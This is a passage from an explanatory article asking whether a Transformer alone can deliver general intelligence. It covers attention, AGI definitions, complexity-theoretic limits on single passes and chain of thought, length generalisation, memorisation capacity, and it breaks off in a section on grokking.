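# Can a Transformer Alone Deliver General Intelligence?

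## What does it mean for a Transformer alone to be generally intelligent?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the sequence draws information from other positions through attention, a form of weighted averaging. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now use it. Some researchers expect this design to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with enough training, meaning competence across the range of intellectual tasks people can do, including learning new ones. Others think it lacks something that general intelligence requires.

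The dispute is hard to assess because "alone", "can deliver" and "general intelligence" each have several meanings, and people can seem to disagree when they are only using different ones. They can also easily confuse the architecture (the design of the network) with how developers train it or the software they put around it.

### From text to prediction

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The architecture fixes the form of the calculation, and training sets the weights.

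Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Tokens can also encode data other than language, and Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, wrote a chess position as 77 tokens. The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that represents the token, in a learned table. In the 2017 network, each vector had 512 entries. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

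Next comes attention. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at this position, the key represents the kind of information available there, and the value is the information itself. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

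$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key. Softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In this example, the network is given the three tokens "Mary lost her" and is about to predict a fourth. The numbers are invented, d_k is 4, and the query at "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

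| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The output at "her" is the weighted sum of the values: 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10) = (7.55, 3.35). Most of it comes from "Mary", which is useful for working out whose belongings are meant.

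Without the division by √d_k, the weights would have been much more uneven, at 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The effect gets worse as keys get longer, because if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token. A small change in the scores then hardly changes the output, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was the problem, but *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives it as the standard explanation.

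A language model also needs a mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "lost" can use "Mary" but not "her". The software sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, and softmax turns them into weights of zero. One attention calculation per layer is too few, because a single weighted average blurs different kinds of relationship together. The 2017 network ran eight calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and with keys of 64 entries, then joined the results.

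After attention comes a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward part expands each position's vector from 512 entries to 2,048, replaces negative numbers with zero, and shrinks the vector back to 512. Attention moves information between positions, while the feed-forward part transforms it within each position. For both parts, the network adds the input back to the output. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) compares this shortcut to the gates in older recurrent networks, which kept the training signal from fading.

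Each layer of a Transformer combines attention with a feed-forward network. The original Transformer had six layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Language models commonly keep only the writing half, as did Ruoss and colleagues, whose largest chess network has 16 layers. A recurrent network processes a text one symbol at a time, so longer texts take more successive steps. A Transformer processes all positions at once, which suits modern chips and made training much faster. But because the number of layers is fixed, a hard question gets as many successive steps as an easy one, and this puts formal limits on what one run through the layers can compute.

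At the end, the network multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "Mary lost her", it might give "way" a probability of 0.2 and "wallet" 0.1. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one.

### Where the weights come from

In next-token prediction, the right answer is the token that comes next in the training text. If that token is "wallet" and the network gave it probability 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. An algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss, shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Because of the mask, one run over a passage yields a prediction at every position.

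Supervised training needs correct answers from an outside source. Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Ruoss and colleagues used the judgements of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and they point out that this method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to produce a network that does much better than its source. This limit comes from the training method, not from the Transformer's design.

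In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a procedure scores it (for example, by whether a game was won or a program passed its tests), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so nobody has to supply the right answers. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned this way by playing against itself. Developers of language models now typically start with next-token prediction and add the other methods afterwards. When such a model fails at something, the cause may be what its developers rewarded, and the same architecture might not fail if trained differently.

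### Alone

On the strictest reading, "a Transformer alone" means a single pass. The input runs through all the layers once and produces one output, with no intermediate text, so any thinking has to happen within the layers.

A looser reading allows a chain of thought, which is text that the model writes before it answers and can read back as input. Each token takes another pass through the network, and each pass can use the text produced so far, so the number of layers no longer fixes the number of successive steps. The network's weights and design stay the same. This does need a little outside software, a loop that picks each token and feeds it back, but the loop adds no knowledge of the problem.

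Under the loosest reading, the network runs inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text available to it as input) and runs it repeatedly. A harness may store notes in files, search the web or execute programs the model has written.

Someone can consistently accept the claim on the harness reading and reject it on the single-pass reading. Suppose an engineer believes that 16 layers, or 100, can't carry out a calculation of ten thousand steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. She will deny that a single pass could ever be generally intelligent, since plenty of intellectual work requires long chains of dependent steps. She may still believe that the same network could do all of that work if it were run ten thousand times with its results saved in a file. Claims about what people can do are similarly ambiguous. In *On the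 Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks that human minds are badly suited to, yet most adults can do it with pencil and paper.

The harness reading can credit a Transformer with abilities that belong to the harness. With the chess engine Stockfish in its harness, any language model able to pass on the moves would play superb chess, but nobody would credit the Transformer. Less extreme cases are harder to judge, and the choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, played without instructions, that the ARC Prize foundation uses to test how well AI systems learn. In mid-2026, its official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling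 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize also found a large gap when it tested the later GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's own minimal harness and 99.9% with one built on OpenAI's context management. Both scores reflect help from a harness, because even the minimal one lets the model carry notes from one move to the next. In a third setup, which could execute code, Astra wrote its own maze solver for one of the games. ARC Prize attributes results of that kind to the model and its tools together, which seems right for measurement. Whether to call the result the Transformer's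 achievement depends on whether the hard part was writing the solver or running it, and here it was presumably the writing.

### Can deliver

In its weakest sense, "a Transformer alone can deliver general intelligence" means that some setting of the weights would make the network generally intelligent. A stronger version is that the usual training methods would find such a setting, given enough examples and time. The strongest is that they would find it with the data and computing power that people can actually obtain. Each version implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

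If the network can be any size, it is easy to show that suitable weights exist, because a big enough network could store the answers to any finite list of questions. The claim is only interesting for networks that someone could build. Proving that no such network has suitable weights would refute all three versions of the claim. A proof that they exist would still leave open whether anyone could find them.

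In practice a disappointing result rarely shows which version has failed, because the same test score can fit several explanations. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks that fall short of Stockfish, and they name a changed architecture, better optimisation and more data as possible remedies. If the architecture is at fault, perhaps no setting of the weights at that size would match Stockfish. If the optimisation is at fault, a good setting exists but training missed it. If the data is at fault, training would have found a good setting with more or better examples.

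### General intelligence

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's principles of April 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The Charter's definition is based on results at work, regardless of how much data the system consumed or what software surrounds it, so it fits the harness reading. It also requires autonomy, so a model that needs a person to check every step would fail, however clever its output. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. Google DeepMind's scheme of levels is more exact on this point. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, it compares AI with people skilled at the task and puts "competent" AGI at the 50th percentile of those people and "expert" AGI at the 90th.

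Chollet objects to using skill as the measure of intelligence. Developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by training on unlimited data, and the resulting system may still be unable to cope with anything new. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge (its "priors"), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it practised. If two systems start with similar priors and get the same practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

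He makes the last of those factors precise with H(s), the length of the shortest program that produces s. The generalisation difficulty of a task is

$$GD=\frac{H(\text{solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{H(\text{solution})}$$

where "solution" is the shortest program good enough for the test and "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. The ratio is the share of the solution that is still missing once one has the training solution. It is zero if whatever worked in training also works in the test, and such a task, however hard, involves no generalisation.

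On this account, generality comes in degrees and is always relative to a range of tasks. Chollet proposes using the human range. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, turns this into a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, grants that this kind of efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to it.

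Chollet would class a network trained on one game, with its weights then frozen, as a "skill program", and would count the training algorithm that produced it as the intelligent system. A frozen language model can still learn a new game during a test, but what it learns has to be in the text it reads back. Chollet's standard therefore applies either to the Transformer architecture together with its training procedure, or to a trained model with a chain of thought or a harness, but hardly to a single pass through the model.

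Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and test ten abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability contributes up to 10% of a total score, and AGI means 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system that retains nothing between sessions could still get a high total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system at 90% with no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. The objection weakens the score as a measure of progress but doesn't affect the threshold for AGI, since a score of 100% requires full marks on every ability, however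 they are weighted.

Hendrycks and colleagues are much less willing than OpenAI's Charter to give credit for a harness. They describe very long contexts and external search as "capability contortions" that hide a missing memory. But it isn't settled what a fair test would allow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists among the open questions whether memory, tools and prompting conditions are comparable between humans and machines. As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. This would be a form of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. Such a module could leave the attention and feed-forward layers largely as they are. A score of zero for memory storage is therefore evidence against freezing the weights, and only possibly against the Transformer.

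A hypothetical system shows how far the definitions diverge. After months of training on each occupation, it does most paid work better than people and without supervision, but it keeps nothing from one week to the next except notes in files. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter. Chollet would ask how well it does in an occupation nobody trained it for, with no more practice than a human beginner gets. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it an AGI score of at most 90%.

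### The two claims

Ruoss and colleagues make a careful case for the Transformer, concluding that large Transformers are "a powerful technique for general algorithm approximation" and more than "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns. Anyone who thinks intelligence is a matter of running the right algorithms can then argue that enough scale and training will make a Transformer generally intelligent. Ruoss and colleagues don't make that argument, and they acknowledge that even matching Stockfish may need a new architecture.

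People who expect general intelligence soon often argue from the trend in capabilities. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects researchers' remarks on whether anything is still missing, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the rate at which capabilities were rising suggested arrival by 2026 or 2027. He was referring to whole systems trained by every available method, so his expectation doesn't require the Transformer alone to be enough in any strict sense.

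The same post quotes Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, on whether the Transformer is the last architecture that AI will need: "I'm pretty sure it isn't". Some critics argue more specifically that general intelligence requires kinds of information processing that a stack of matrix multiplications and simple functions can reproduce only with an impractical amount of computing power. These critics accept that suitable weights may exist, but deny that the network required would be feasible to build and run.

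## What can a Transformer compute in principle?

The weakest version of the claim that a Transformer alone can deliver general intelligence requires only that suitable weights exist. Since 2019, computer scientists have proved theorems about which problems a Transformer could solve with the right weights. The question is trivial for a network of unlimited size, so most of these theorems fix the number of layers and let the input length n, measured in tokens, grow.

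### Why depth limits a single pass

In a single pass, information moves between positions only once per layer. A longer input gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Theorists therefore compare the Transformer to a circuit, a set of simple gates wired together without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

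TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows only polynomially, for example as n² or n³ but not as 2ⁿ. In addition to AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let the circuits count. Adding up a long list of numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC⁰. Roughly, the class covers whatever a large enough number of processors working in parallel could finish in a fixed number of rounds.

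Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰ in a single pass if each of its internal numbers is limited to a constant times log n bits, where n is the input length. That is enough precision to record a position in the input (20 bits can number a million positions). The idea of the proof is that circuits of fixed depth can do the multiplications, divisions and sums over all positions that make up a layer, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the depth fixed. The result holds for every setting of the weights, so no training method can remove this limit.

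The precision assumption is, if anything, generous, since real networks use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the input is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with a constant number of bits, and rounding after every addition as real hardware does, a single pass falls into AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. Such a network can't determine whether a long enough string has an odd or even number of 1s. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the TC⁰ bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

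This matters only if useful problems lie outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal list several that a single pass could not solve exactly at every length, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a string fits a given grammar. But the list depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than classes such as P, the class of problems an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ and P differ.

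One result does without the conjecture. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen and colleagues about tasks in which each function in a series takes its input from the result of the one before. An L-layer Transformer with H heads, d entries per head and p bits per number can't solve the L-step version if

$$H\,d\,p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

This proves an impossibility, but only for impractically long prompts. At 16 bits per number, the left-hand side for the 2017 Transformer is 8 × 64 × 16 = 8,192. Even for a single layer of that width, the theorem applies only to prompts of about 4 × 10⁶² tokens or more.

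### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under A, and someone keeps swapping pairs of them.

| Places swapped | Row afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D B E A |

The ball ends up in the fifth place. Counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find it, because the order matters. Starting from A B C D E, swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes A to the third place, while the same swaps in reverse order take it to the second.

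In a single pass, the network is given only the left-hand column and must compute the last row within its layers. It can use fewer layers than there are swaps because it can combine swaps. The first two swaps together move whatever was in place 1 to place 5, and the last two leave place 5 alone, so all four move the ball from 1 to 5. In the first layer, each position could merge its own swap with the previous one. In the second layer, it could merge that pair with the pair before it. After r layers it would have the combined effect of 2ʳ swaps, so ten thousand swaps would take 14 layers.

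The engineer who doubts that 16 layers can carry out ten thousand dependent steps would be wrong about the cups, because the network can work out stretches of the sequence separately and join them afterwards. She is probably right about other calculations, such as repeatedly squaring a number and each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number whose prime factors are unknown. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for that calculation.

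Even for the cups, merging in pairs needs more layers as the sequence gets longer. With four cups, a cleverer method could finish in a fixed number of layers at every length, because the rearrangements of four objects break down into stages that counting can handle. In algebra, a group that breaks down this way is called solvable, and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for such groups. The rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is as hard as anything in NC¹, a class of circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. A fixed-depth method for five cups would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰, which most theorists expect to be impossible.

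He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on a task closely related to the cups in *Ceiling of a Task*. It uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 moves. Merging moves in pairs would have given 4, 16 and 256, so the 2- and 4-layer networks beat that method and the 8-layer network fell short of it. Training supplied the correct arrangement after every move, so sparse feedback can't explain the limit. Networks that wrote down each arrangement were right every time, up to the longest sequence tested, 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy dropped to about 1 in 60, the level expected from guessing.

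### What the written steps buy

With a chain of thought, each pass only has to read the last row and the next swap, exchange two letters and write the new row. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a result that would have sat many layers up becomes an input to the next pass. They proved that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. Each step computes one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs, and the feed-forward part combines them.

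Having more to learn from does not seem to be the only reason written steps help a network. Li and colleagues tested this on rearrangements of five objects by giving some networks the intermediate arrangements as training targets, without letting them read their own answers back. These networks mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than picking one of the five objects at random.

How much a chain of thought adds to what a Transformer can compute depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. Most of the table below comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), but the first row uses a tighter bound by Li and colleagues.

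| Growth in the number of steps | Steps when n = 1,000 | What a Transformer can then solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log n | about 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| n | 1,000 | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial | a billion for n³ | Exactly the class P, including linear equations |

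Ten steps add nothing because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain at once. If each written token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains, and the circuit keeps the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it. A thousand tokens allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, which is too many to check this way.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to school mathematics. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions in a single pass only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. If it writes out its working, five layers of constant width suffice, and four are enough for systems of linear equations. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that every number fits in one token. In the experiments,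 three-layer networks that wrote out their working were almost always right, even on systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Networks trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, even though some had more layers.

Later work has looked more closely at how many steps a task needs. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps makes new problems solvable. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a count is odd or even take a number of steps at least proportional to n. However, the proof assumes an idealised kind of attention in which each head reads exactly one position. Real heads average over many positions, which lets them count, so the bound doesn't carry over directly. Few lower bounds exist for more realistic models. A billion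 passes through a large network would hardly be practical, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this problem for polynomial chains in general.

### With unlimited steps

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute anything a Turing machine can, which, as far as anyone knows, means anything computable. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that Transformers are Turing-complete without any external memory.

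In the usual construction, the network records what the machine does at each step, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves, instead of storing a tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how the network then finds the symbol the machine is reading. It adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then. Attention is well suited to this kind of look-up.

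The original proof relied on infinitely precise numbers, which could hold unlimited information. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof needed precision that grows only as the logarithm of the number of tokens, but it assumed attention that splits its weight equally among the chosen positions, a mask that also hides the current position, and a slightly modified normalisation step. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved a version for the softmax attention that real models use, although for problems in general the proof needed an encoding of the distance between tokens.

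All of these proofs still assume that the chain can grow without limit and that the network can read all of it. A real model can read only a limited number of tokens, and a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of that length, so strictly speaking the model is a finite-state machine. A laptop is one too, because its memory is finite, but people still find it useful to think of laptops as universal computers. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states such results in a more practical form: given a limit on time and memory, one can construct a Transformer that simulates a machine within that limit.

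Even so, Turing-completeness is weak evidence of intelligence. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, is Turing-complete too. For a Transformer, as for the Game of Life, it is hard to find a program that produces intelligent behavior.

### Expressible and learnable

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. It lies in TC⁰, so the log-precision bound does not rule out solving it in a single pass, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough when they trained and tested on strings of the same length. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Their Transformers did little better than guessing on parity, while an older recurrent design solved it.

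The Transformers had failed at length generalisation, which means handling inputs longer than any in training. Many settings of the weights give the right answers up to length 40, but only some of them still work at length 41, and training does not directly select for those.

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a Transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language they defined, with operations that Transformers should find easy to learn. Parity has no obvious short RASP-L program. When they changed the format of parity and addition so that a short program did exist, for instance by adding written steps, length generalisation improved. That supports the conjecture, but they tested it only on small networks and artificial tasks, and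 it remains a rule of thumb.

Research on rearranging objects supports the same conclusion. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) finds that Transformers learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length instead of one procedure for all lengths. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) presented the task as traces of running code, and Transformers still failed where some recurrent designs succeeded.

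He and colleagues found two cases where theory does not rule out success, but training failed. A fixed-depth circuit exists for one family of rearrangements, yet on sequences of 128 moves their networks reached only 25% accuracy, which is what a network gets by working out the easy part and guessing the rest. In the second case, they trained networks to write down only every second arrangement, or fewer. A network that can follow about 30 moves in a single pass should easily combine two per step, but every network trained this way did no better than guessing.

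Some results on length generalisation are positive. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary training can teach a one-layer Transformer to track a changing state step by step. How far this skill extends to longer sequences depends on the task's algebraic structure. Feng and colleagues trained a network on expressions with up to 15 operators, and it still did well with 16 to 18, though this is a small increase. Jiang and colleagues proved their Turing-completeness result for a class of Transformers defined so that length generalisation is possible, so Turing completeness doesn't rule it out.

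In most of these experiments, someone who already knew the algorithm wrote out the steps for the network to imitate. A generally intelligent system would have to find useful steps itself. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a link-following task that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth Transformer can solve without intermediate steps. It proves that reinforcement learning that rewards just the final answer can lead a Transformer to a step-by-step method, but only with the right training data.

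It is therefore risky to blame the architecture whenever a language model loses track of something. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* warns that the theorems don't establish the cause of errors on finite inputs. For example, He et al. described rotations of an object in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is much weaker than today's leading systems, and let it reason at length. It named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. A chain of thought is enough for this task in principle, and a tiny network trained directly on the task is perfect at 128 rotations, so Qwen3-32B's errors weren't due to a lack of layers.

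### Chess on a larger board

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Their version of chess has more pieces as the board grows and no fifty-move rule to cut games short. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. A Transformer of polynomial size that writes polynomially many steps therefore can't play perfectly on every board. The same limit applies to recurrent networks, conventional chess programs and any other algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

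Yet this does not apply to ordinary chess, which has a 64-square board and a finite number of positions. A table with the best move for each position would play perfectly. The table would be far too big to build, but complexity classes describe only how difficulty grows with n, which is fixed in ordinary chess. The TC⁰ bound places no limit on ordinary chess for the same reason, since the 77-token encoding that Ruoss and colleagues used has a fixed length. Experiments are needed to find out how well a 16-layer network of buildable size can play in a single pass, especially since even grandmasters play far from perfectly.

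### The three readings of "alone"

If a Transformer must answer in a single pass, the theorems show, assuming the usual conjecture, that no network of fixed depth and practical size can solve problems like the five cups exactly at every length. Human-level general intelligence doesn't require this, since people can't do it in their heads either, and a deep enough network might handle every length that comes up in practice. But experiments suggest that current models would lose a lot of accuracy without written reasoning. When He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open models with filler on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Larger models solved more problems without their reasoning, but they lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. Developers had trained these models to reason in writing, so models built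 to answer immediately might lose less.

A chain of thought removes the barrier in principle, because for every computable task, some Transformer can do it if allowed to write as much as it needs. In practice, some tasks would take too many steps to be practical, and a real model can read back only a limited amount of text. The computability theorems therefore don't support the claim that a Transformer with a chain of thought can't be generally intelligent. An argument for that claim has to rest on what models learn in training or on the resources required.

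A harness mainly eases the limit on memory. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier construction by Schuurmans that simulates a Turing machine with a Transformer and an external memory. No harness can make perfect play on every n-by-n board feasible, but people can't manage that either.

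## Does a Transformer do more than repeat its training data?

Theorems about what a Transformer can compute don't establish what it learns in training. One well-known view is that it learns only to recombine text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its name. The paper is mostly about the costs and social harms of ever larger language models, but it also describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

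They reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings, while a language model is trained only on the forms. They argued that people find the output meaningful because people read intentions into any fluent language. They also cited work in which removing accidental clues from tests of language understanding showed how much the models had relied on them. They were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors.

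If understanding requires an intention to communicate, no experiment on a network's answers can show whether it understands. But Bender and colleagues also denied that the text it generates rests on "any model of the world", and researchers can test that claim.

The claim that a Transformer only repeats its training data can mean at least three things. In the exact-recall version, the network looks up an answer it stored during training. In the interpolation version, it blends the answers to similar training examples. In the no-rules version, it never uses the rules that generated the data, whatever else it does. A pupil asked for the square of 21 could remember that it is 441, guess 442 because that is halfway between 20² = 400 and 22² = 484, or use the rule and multiply 21 by 21. Because a right answer rarely shows which method produced it, researchers either control the training data so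 they know what it contains or examine the network's internal computations.

### How much text fits in the weights

A network needs storage capacity to recall its training data exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training small Transformers on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern, so a network can predict them only if it has stored them. With a vocabulary of 2,048, each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. The better a trained network predicts a sequence, the fewer bits it takes to encode the sequence using the network's predictions. The researchers counted the bits saved as memorised.

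As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of its training text. Text compresses well, but not by a factor close to 2,000.

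That calculation extrapolates from networks with at most 20 million weights, and other methods give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for facts, and the experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 for random labels. Lower figures strengthen the conclusion. The true capacity could be higher, since training may not find the densest way to store information. But a 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, and even at that capacity the 8-billion-weight model would have room for less than a quarter of one percent of its training text.

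A network can still store particular passages word for word. Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text without duplicates, then gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages to complete. Networks trained on very few passages could complete all of them. Networks trained on the most text completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so they succeeded when the passage was predictable. But real training sets contain many duplicates, and Bender and colleagues noted that others had already extracted personal information from a language model.

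Recall can also inflate test scores. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants scored higher. One possible reason is that the training data included the 2024 questions and their answers.

For reasoning, models seem to learn mostly methods from their training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how strongly individual training documents affected the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code. The estimates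 are approximate and cover a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so some answers may have appeared in documents outside the sample. A model that learns a method from examples may also still be interpolating between them. It is easier to tell whether a network has learned a rule if the task has a rule that is known exactly.

### A rule for clock arithmetic

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113. The complete table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on parts of tables like this one. They wrote each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input gave no indication that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

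In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got that half right within about a thousand steps, but took close to a million to master the other half. The researchers called this late generalisation "grokking". Exact recall can't explain the network's success on the second half, because those answers were never in the training data.

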